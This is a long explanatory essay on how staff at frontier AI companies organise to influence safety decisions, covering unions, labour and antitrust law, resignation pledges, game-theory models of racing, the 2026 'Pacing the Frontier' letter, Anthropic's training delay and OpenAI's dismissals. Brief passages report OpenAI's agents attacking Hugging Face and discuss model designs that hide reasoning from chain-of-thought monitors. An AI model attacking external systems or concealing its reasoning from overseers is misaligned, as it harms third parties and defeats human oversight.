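They could still lose a recognition vote. In late November, staff at the British studios of Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, voted 75.3% to 24.7% against recognising a union on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Rockstar had fired 31 union members a year earlier. The active members turned out to be unrepresentative, whether because the firings frightened the others or because the others didn't want a union.

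If the DeepMind union wins, the next dispute will be over what it may negotiate. According to Steinhorn, management says staff can bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. Google is probably right about what the law can force it to discuss. The unions' own petition covers only "Pay, Hours & Holidays", the subjects of compulsory recognition. But a company can agree to negotiate over more, and *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists "allocation of work or duties" among the subjects a collective agreement can cover. A right to refuse certain projects fits that description much better than a demand to cancel a government contract.

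A right to refuse could also bind Google more tightly than its AI principles did. Lewis Silkin explains that most British collective agreements are binding "in honour only", so a union can't enforce them in court. But some terms become part of each employee's own contract, and the employee can sue over those. Google couldn't change 1,200 employment contracts as easily as it could delete a sentence from its website.

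To win anything beyond pay and hours, the union would have to make refusing its demands harmful to the company. Organisers have talked of "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing work likely to substantially improve products such as Gemini. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who helped to organise the union and resigned in October, thought petitions were no longer effective. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Employees told Steinhorn that managers had been wary of pushing too hard against the union since her resignation attracted publicity. That suggests managers fear losing staff or further embarrassment, though the employees have an interest in saying so.

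The drive is about how people use AI, and some of its supporters don't share the worry that AI systems could escape control. Liguori thinks attention to "rogue" models helps executives avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now. Still, two of the demands could serve other safety purposes with little rewording. Staff could use a right of refusal to decline work on a model that had failed a safety test, and an ethics body could review releases as well as military contracts.

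Employees who agree to oppose a military contract may not agree as easily to demand a delay to the main model. A researcher can oppose one such contract without objecting to the rest of Google's business, but a delay would disrupt most colleagues' work and might reduce the value of their shares. Many of them also think the danger is exaggerated. A right to refuse work is also weak when only a few people use it, because the company can give the work to someone else.

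*Unions for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people worried about AI could help found a union and build a safety culture into it from the start. It notes that unions in other industries have often improved safety and protected people who report hazards. However, the hazards in those industries usually threaten the union's own members, such as miners working under a bad roof, while AI researchers' warnings mostly concern risks to other people.

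One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American staff worry more about the risk of human extinction than about military contracts, and that this worry might be enough to start a union movement in the US. The employee added that some people at Anthropic were interested in organising, partly because they feared the company's governance would concentrate power.

### What American law requires and protects

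In 2025, unions represented only 4.4% of American workers in computer occupations, compared with 11.2% of all American workers, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires an employer to bargain with its employees' union over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". The union may raise other lawful subjects, but the employer can decline to discuss them, and the union may not insist on them as a condition of reaching an agreement. Choices about products and customers are usually among these optional subjects. In a 1964 case, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that employers have no duty to bargain over decisions "which lie at the core of entrepreneurial control", and the Supreme Court later relied on his reasoning.

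A decision to release a model almost certainly belongs to that core. A union could still bargain over rules that affect its members' daily work, such as a right to decline a project or protection from dismissal without good cause. If a company dissolved its safety team because it was changing direction, the union could probably negotiate over transfers and severance but not over the decision itself. It would have a stronger claim to bargain over the decision if the company dissolved the team to cut labour costs.

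The Act also leaves out supervisors. A supervisor has authority over other employees, for example to hire, discipline or direct them, and uses independent judgement in exercising it. A "team lead" who has no such authority can still join. Directing AI agents doesn't make an engineer a supervisor, because the agents aren't employees. The courts also exclude managers who set company policy, which could rule out some of the senior researchers a company would least like to lose.

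A company may hire permanent replacements for employees who strike over pay or conditions, under a rule dating from a 1938 Supreme Court case, *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*. The strikers legally remain employees, but those who have been replaced must wait for vacancies. Employees who strike over an unfair labour practice, such as the dismissal of organisers, can get their jobs back when the strike ends. Permanent replacement is less of a threat to researchers with scarce skills than to most workers, because the company would struggle to replace them, but a striker on a work visa may be unable to wait for a vacancy.

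The National Labor Relations Act gives staff some protection even without a union. It covers "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", which generally means two or more employees acting together over their working conditions. In 1959, seven workers without a union walked out of a freezing machine shop in Baltimore, and their employer fired them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1962 that the firings were illegal.

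Researchers who jointly complained that launch deadlines left them no time to sleep would be in a similar position. Those who wrote that a model might endanger the public would have a much weaker claim to legal protection, because their letter would concern the product and not their jobs. They could strengthen their claim by linking the danger to their own work, for instance by objecting to a rule that punishes people for reporting failed tests. An American version of DeepMind's research strike would also be risky, since the law generally doesn't protect people who stay at work and draw their pay while refusing part of the job.

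### Pledging to resign

American law lets companies refuse to bargain over strategy, so a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong proposed a way to get the main benefit of a union without forming one. In the post's example, a researcher joins a company because of its safety promises and tells the boss their red lines, the events that would make them quit. The boss seems to take this seriously. Months later the company breaks its promises, and the researcher finds that one person's threat to leave changes nothing. If they stay and name a new red line, the boss has even less reason to believe them.

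One proposal is for many employees to sign the same public agreement to resign if the company crosses certain red lines. A third party could keep the names confidential, tell the company only how many people had signed, and perhaps rule on whether the company had crossed a line. The conditional pledge described earlier, which binds signers once enough others have joined, solves the problem of going first. With this agreement, the company would also know in advance which actions would lead staff to resign.

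The author thinks that writing the red lines is the hard part. Nobody will give up millions of dollars in unvested shares because a model behaved badly in one test. A line that only a catastrophe would cross is no use either, since by then resigning would achieve little. The signers also disagree about which risks matter, so a condition added to satisfy one may put off another.

A precise line leaves less room to argue about whether the company has crossed it, but makes it easier for the company to stop just short. Suppose the signers promise to leave if the company starts a training run above a certain size before outsiders have tested the previous model. The company could split the run in two, or hire a friendly tester to do a brief test. The author expects a company that doesn't care about safety to look for such gaps. Letting the third party judge the spirit of the agreement would close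 some of them, but then the staff would be promising to quit based on someone else's opinion.

Signers may break a pledge to resign even when its trigger is clear. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly dropped its commitment to pause, which would have unmistakably triggered a pledge naming that event. But some signers would surely have accepted the company's argument about less careful rivals and stayed. Courts don't order people to resign, so the pledge depends on embarrassment and on whether colleagues keep their word.

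The author hopes that a long list of signatures would be credible evidence that a company's employees care about safety, because signing involves a sacrifice. But signers give up little until they have to leave, so a long list would be weaker evidence than the author hopes. It would be more informative if nobody signed, provided that everyone knew about the pledge and trusted whoever kept the names.

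The post suggests that nonprofits could offer jobs to people on visas, since many nonprofits can sponsor H-1B workers outside the annual cap. The jobs would have to be real, and a nonprofit might have to find work for dozens of researchers in the same week. One reader concluded that organising lab employees was less valuable than they had thought, because so few would give up their unvested shares. Someone replied that people who resign also lose their bargaining power with the company.

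Matt Bruenig, an American labour lawyer and commentator, largely disagreed with the author's pessimism about unions, and his reply convinced the author that a union was more feasible. Another reader listed clauses that a union contract could contain: dismissal only for just cause, help with immigration, guaranteed severance, and shares that keep vesting during a strike. The union could also build a strike fund. With these clauses, staff would lose less by defying the company, and all of them concern ordinary conditions of employment, which an American employer has to discuss with a union. They wouldn't give the union a say over releases. But a threat to strike for a month without losing shares would be more believable than a promise to resign and forfeit them.

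### Board seats and works councils

Staff have to organise each letter or strike from scratch, so some want a permanent role in making decisions. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a seat in the ethics review, or even on Alphabet's board, could restore the leverage employees have lost. In his Brookings essay, Bahat asks how the argument over firing a chief executive might go if staff had elected a director.

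German law gives employees a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of many companies with more than 500 staff, and half in companies with more than 2,000. In 1994 Germany stopped requiring the one-third share for newly founded stock corporations below a certain size, while most older ones had to keep it. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compared companies founded just before and just after the change. Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages or labour's share of income, and investment was, if anything, higher where they sat on the board.

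*What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), by Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer, reviewed the wider evidence on worker directors and works councils and found that their effects on workers and companies were mostly zero or small and positive. Its first explanation is that these laws give workers little real authority. It also notes that countries with such laws tend to have a lot of informal consultation anyway. American AI companies may have less informal consultation, so a formal seat could matter more there, but that is a guess.

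The research should reassure executives who fear that staff directors would ruin the company. It is less encouraging for safety-concerned staff, and it measures wages, jobs and investment, which are poor guides to how a board treats a danger to the public. At Volkswagen, employee representatives held half the seats on the supervisory board while the company sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. There is no sign that most of those representatives knew, but their presence didn't bring the fraud to light. A director elected by staff may also put jobs and the share price first, because most of the voters do.

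A works council is more involved in daily decisions. In Germany, the employer must inform it about many subjects and needs its consent on some, including working hours and technology that monitors staff. It has no comparable say over what the company sells. An AI company could go further by showing a council test results before a release and requiring executives to answer its objections in writing.

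American companies would have to design such a council carefully, because the labour act forbids employers to dominate or finance an employee body that deals with them over pay or working conditions. Congress wrote that rule to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled. A council that discussed only the safety of models would probably be legal, but it would have to leave workload and retaliation to someone else, although both affect whether its members feel able to speak freely.

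## Coordination between staff of rival companies

A union or works council can pressure only one employer, and the employer can answer that slowing down alone would let a less careful company take the lead. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. To counter it, staff need to show that rivals would slow down too, and employees of those rivals are best placed to help.

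Staff at different companies can sign a joint letter to show their executives how widespread a concern is. They can also develop technical standards and tests together. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites as an example of joint safety testing. Staff can also point to a rival's policy and ask their own managers for one like it. People who change jobs, as AI researchers often do, take their standards with them.

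How much any of this achieves depends on why the companies are racing.

### When a letter can help

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between racing and pacing, where pacing means limiting how fast they develop their most capable systems. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for a company, counting both its profits and its share of the harm from any disaster.

In an assurance game, each company would rather pace than race, provided that the other paces too:

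| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Let q be the chance, in A's eyes, that B will pace. Pacing is then worth 4q to A on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. A does at least as well by pacing if

4q ≥ 2 + q, which means q ≥ 2/3.

If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will pace, A's expected payoff is 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing, so A races. B reasons the same way, and each gets 2, when both could have had 4 by pacing.

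A letter can fix this. If hundreds of employees at both companies sign it, including senior ones, A might raise its estimate of the chance that B will pace to 80%. Pacing then has an expected value of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so A paces. The letter has to be public because B will pace only if it expects A to, which means A must also consider what B believes about A. Private assurances leave room for doubt about what each company expects of the other. A public letter is common knowledge, meaning that everyone can see it and can see that everyone else has seen it.

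In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does best by racing while its rival paces:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Pacing is now worth 3q to A, and racing is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q. Racing is better by 1 whatever A believes about B. If a letter raises q from 50% to 80%, A still races, and expects to do better because a rival that paces is easier to beat.

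Only enforcement helps here. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a company that races, and fine it F when they do. Pacing becomes the better choice when d × F is more than 1. A fine slightly above 1 is therefore enough if inspectors always catch the company, but it has to be more than 10 if they catch it one time in ten.

Staff could impose part of the penalty themselves by quitting. Suppose that if a company raced while its rival paced, enough of its researchers would quit to cut its payoff from 4 to 2.5. Racing would then be worth 1 + 1.5q to company A, where q is the probability that its rival paces, and A would do better to pace whenever q was above two thirds. The prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game, in which a letter can help.

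Even in an assurance game, a company that secretly plans to race does better if its rival paces (a payoff of 3 instead of 2), so it has a reason to sound cooperative. Agreement is also harder with more companies. If A has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to pace, the chance that all four do is only about 66%, just short of the threshold.

AI companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and it isn't obvious which. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer slowing down together but a company that slows alone risks defeat. That description also fits an assurance game. The two games differ in whether a company would slow down if it knew that its rival had. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that in June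 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A company in an assurance game would say that, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might say it too.

Whether rival companies can agree to slow down also depends on beliefs about the danger. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a bigger prize for the winner leaves less room for any agreement. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies the biggest possible prize. Someone who thinks that losing control of AI would be worse than losing the race has more reason to slow down if others do. Concerned staff who persuade colleagues of the danger may therefore make their company more willing to slow down if its rivals do.

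### Staff at Google and OpenAI back a rival

In February 2026, the US Defense Department was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to hold to the same limits. They argued that the department was exploiting each company's fear that the others would give in, and that this could work only if none of the companies knew the others' positions.

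The signers were treating the dispute as an assurance game, but their letter didn't keep the companies to a common position. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days, though it said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Google agreed in April to the "any lawful purpose" deal that its staff also opposed. The letter showed employees where their counterparts stood, but it was much weaker evidence of what rival executives, who made the decisions, would do.

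### *Pacing the Frontier*

Executives did sign the next big cross-company letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees of several frontier companies published on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control them. It argues that the world may need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together.

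Their one request was that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated.

The signers included Amodei and four of his co-founders at Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and head of AI safety and alignment. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user who saved a copy of the list on the first day, counted 1,134 signatures. Almost a quarter of them (267) were anonymous, even though the signers' bosses were signing too. The blogger Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324.

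About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening, according to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The count took its staff numbers from LinkedIn, which listed more than 10,000 people at OpenAI. If OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, as reported elsewhere, its share would be closer to 8%. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

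The organisers got senior people to sign by asking for very little. Someone could sign without believing it was time to slow down. Mowshowitz admired how the organisers had separated preparing to slow down from slowing down now, chosen the word "pacing" over "pause", and left out the full extent of the possible catastrophe. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

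Their personal comments show that some of them agreed on little. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, valued the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

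Anthropic supported the letter. OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI at some point, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. (The signers had not in fact called for a slowdown, and Mowshowitz complained that many opponents ignored the difference.)

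The critics still had reasonable objections. Nolan found the wording careful and slightly vague. It didn't specify what event should trigger a slowdown or who should decide on one, and it didn't commit the companies to anything. Others objected to slowing down at all. Axios reported fears that American companies would lose their lead to China, and pointed out that roughly 40% of the stock market's value was tied to AI.

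In 2023, a more demanding letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead explains that no lab paused because none could be confident the others would follow. Signatures would not change anything in a prisoner's dilemma like this. The 2026 signers, however, were asking for tools that might give labs that confidence by making enforcement possible.

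The letter is also hard to treat as pressure from employees on their leaders. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language, and Amodei, one of the people worried staff would most need to persuade, had signed it.

### From the letter to Anthropic's delay

The US government did not take up the request that summer, but staff kept talking to each other. In late August METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google exchanged views in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. The New York Times interviewed a dozen employees and reported, in an article carried by the Irish Times, that some were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. According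 to two people, some workers joked that they had lost count of the letters they had signed and the group chats they had joined.

That week Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The group wanted to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. Unlike a letter, a lasting group could check a year later whether companies have kept their word. There is no public sign yet that the Coalition has changed a decision, and no reliable count of its members.

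Altman told staff at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed three steps, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek an international agreement.

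Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly backed him, and OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected a slowdown. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

Companies could start giving evaluators access without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic said it would give six METR employees such access. Four METR researchers had already spent 11 weeks at the company, and on November 5 METR reported that development there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described the arrangement as far less independent than that of bank examiners.

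Later that month, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining and asked its rivals to do the same. It proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, to track the pace of development. This is an early example of the tools that the July signers wanted, though a company could report a flattering figure if nobody checked it.

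Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He also wanted Congress to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching safety improvements, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

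The dates are consistent with a staff letter leading a company to slow down, but also with other explanations. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind in September: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both would have worried him without any letter. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, had already mentioned delaying pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. A company about to list its shares might well have acted on that security concern anyway.

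The best evidence for staff influence is that employees were asking executives for a pause the same week Altman and Amodei spoke up. The timing shows that the executives heard the demand, but not that it changed their decision. An internal memo linking the delay to employees' arguments would be much stronger evidence, but none is public.

Outsiders can't check the delay either. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. New products still came out on schedule. Investors showed no sign of minding, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though index funds had to buy them.

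The training delay may have only a tiny effect on the danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued, and rivals were free to carry on. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company that slows down alone can lose a lot of ground to its rivals without delaying dangerous capabilities by much.

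### Keeping AI reasoning readable

Some cross-company efforts have been much narrower. Many of today's models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. People or other software can read those steps and may catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Monitorability is how well such problems can be caught by reading the steps.

In 2025 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper with co-authors including leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argued that a readable chain of thought gives a rare view of how AI agents make decisions, that companies could easily lose that view, and that developers should consider how their design choices affect it. Balesni gave the example of making AI systems "much better at thinking inside their heads", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that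 cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The two men still had this concern when they later joined OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, workers at several AI companies were discussing efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

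By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, that companies should agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. (OpenAI later dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information.)

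On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but he too worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that people can't monitor. OpenAI's research leaders have since said that preserving monitorability "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI".

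The proposal has advantages over a general slowdown. It covers one design choice, researchers at four rival companies had already endorsed the reasoning behind it, and a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable can still sell them. But a company could gain a lot by defecting if hidden reasoning turns out to be much more powerful. The others would struggle to detect the defection, because model designs are among companies' most closely guarded secrets. When Anthropic gave METR employee-like access, it told employees not to share information on "model architectures", which an inspector would need to see.

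### How safety frameworks spread and weakened

A policy can spread without agreement if companies copy one another. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a draft framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, and Meta did so in February 2025.

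Anthropic's policy sorted models into levels based on those used for biological laboratory safety. An AI Safety Level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but unreliably and in no more detail than a web search. A Level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. If Anthropic couldn't immediately provide the required protections, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

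In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. He was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he told the team to take the time it needed for testing. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The link between what staff said and what the company did is clearer here than in anything that followed the July letter.

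Amodei says job candidates help such practices spread. When people say they are joining Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts recruits. The story also flatters Anthropic, and Amodei offers no figures. Government pressure could explain much of the copying, as the Seoul promises suggest.

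Companies can also follow a rival in weakening safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally. That commitment meant pacing even if every other company raced, which has a payoff of zero in both tables. By June 2026 Anthropic was offering to slow down only if others verifiably did the same.

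A conditional offer makes sense in an assurance game, but if every company waits for the others, they all keep racing. Staff at rival companies can still ask their own executives to match a precise, public offer, so Tech Trenches' dismissal of Anthropic's offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will" is too harsh as a judgment of conditional offers in general. But the offer would need to specify which companies have to slow down, by how much, and who checks.

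Some unilateral promises remain, such as OpenAI's commitment in its framework to pause development of a model that reaches its "critical" risk level until it has better controls. Nolan reported that after the Hugging Face attack, several outside experts thought the models involved might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm it. When a company judges its own tests, its staff are often the only people who can tell whether it has kept such a promise.

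### What antitrust law forbids

Antitrust law has given executives another reason not to match each other's offers too openly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some agreements automatically, or "per se", including bare agreements between competitors to limit output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a promise by rival companies to release fewer or less capable models could look very much like such an agreement.

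Coordinating for the sake of safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a national engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. AI companies could reply that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought their products, but their chief lawyers would be reluctant to be the first to test that argument, especially since private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

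The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and others working on similar models should stop until they have dealt with the danger. The pause could be voluntary, set by a collective agreement, organized through a shared auditor, or required by law. Felstead finds little antitrust risk when each company decides for itself, more when they share an auditor, and a great deal when they sign an agreement. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause hold in a prisoner's dilemma are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

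The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. Four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down and so made their subscriptions less valuable. They rely on the endorsements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis on the day the essay appeared, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The complaint also includes Amodei's remark that the government might need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs still have a lot to prove, because publicly saying that a rival is right falls short of agreeing on a release date.

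Lawyers disagree about how serious the problem is. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies limited their own options by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about developing safety procedures together. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports both views and notes that European regulators fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean up emissions beyond what the law required. An AI standard that no company may exceed could do similar harm.

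AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. In 2014, officials accepted the sharing of technical information about cyberattacks. Companies could probably share AI vulnerabilities and incident reports on similar terms, but discussing release dates or training plans would be much riskier.

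Employees are in a different position from their companies because an engineer who writes publicly that every lab should slow down does not commit an employer to anything. American courts also protect people who petition the government, even when competitors do it together, and the *Pacing the Frontier* signers were petitioning the government. The subscribers suing the four companies say they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

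That protection has limits. A court might treat a chief executive's signature on a staff letter differently from a researcher's, because a chief executive can commit the company. Employees who tell friends at a rival when their company plans to start its next training run are sharing sensitive information, which could help prove an agreement between the companies if they do it on their employer's behalf. Workers have a separate antitrust exemption for organising over pay and conditions, but it may not cover researchers at several companies who jointly refuse to work until their employers slow down.

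Staff who want a binding slowdown have good reason to ask for a law as well as for promises from their employers. If Congress required every developer to stop at a given level of danger, companies that complied would not be conspiring. The same law could set the penalties and inspections needed to keep companies from defecting, as they would be tempted to do in a prisoner's dilemma.

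## Confidentiality, dismissal and legal protection

Employees who discuss a slowdown with people outside the company face a greater risk from their employer than from an antitrust court. An AI company can dismiss someone for revealing its secrets, which often include the best evidence of a danger. Whether the law protects the employee depends mostly on whom they told.

Suppose an engineer learns that most of a planned model's reasoning would be hidden from people. Raising an objection with a manager, or in the company's chat system, is internal dissent. If the company has asked the engineer to brief an outside safety organisation, the briefing is authorised contact. Reporting the danger to a state attorney general is whistleblowing, because the law protects that channel. Giving the design to a journalist is normally leaking, even if the engineer is right about the danger and the public benefits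 from hearing about it.

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Staff who fear a race also have reason to guard technical secrets, because a leaked technique could help every rival build a more capable model. American trade secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that ignored small leaks might weaken its case against a large one.

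But outsiders may need the same secrets to judge a danger. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes this as a key sticking point between AI companies and the people who evaluate them. For example, whether people can follow a model's reasoning depends partly on its internal design.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

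OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Tomek Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and on the proposal to keep models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). All three had publicly criticised the industry or their employer. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

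OpenAI's staff had disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice-president who oversees research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to help analyse the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

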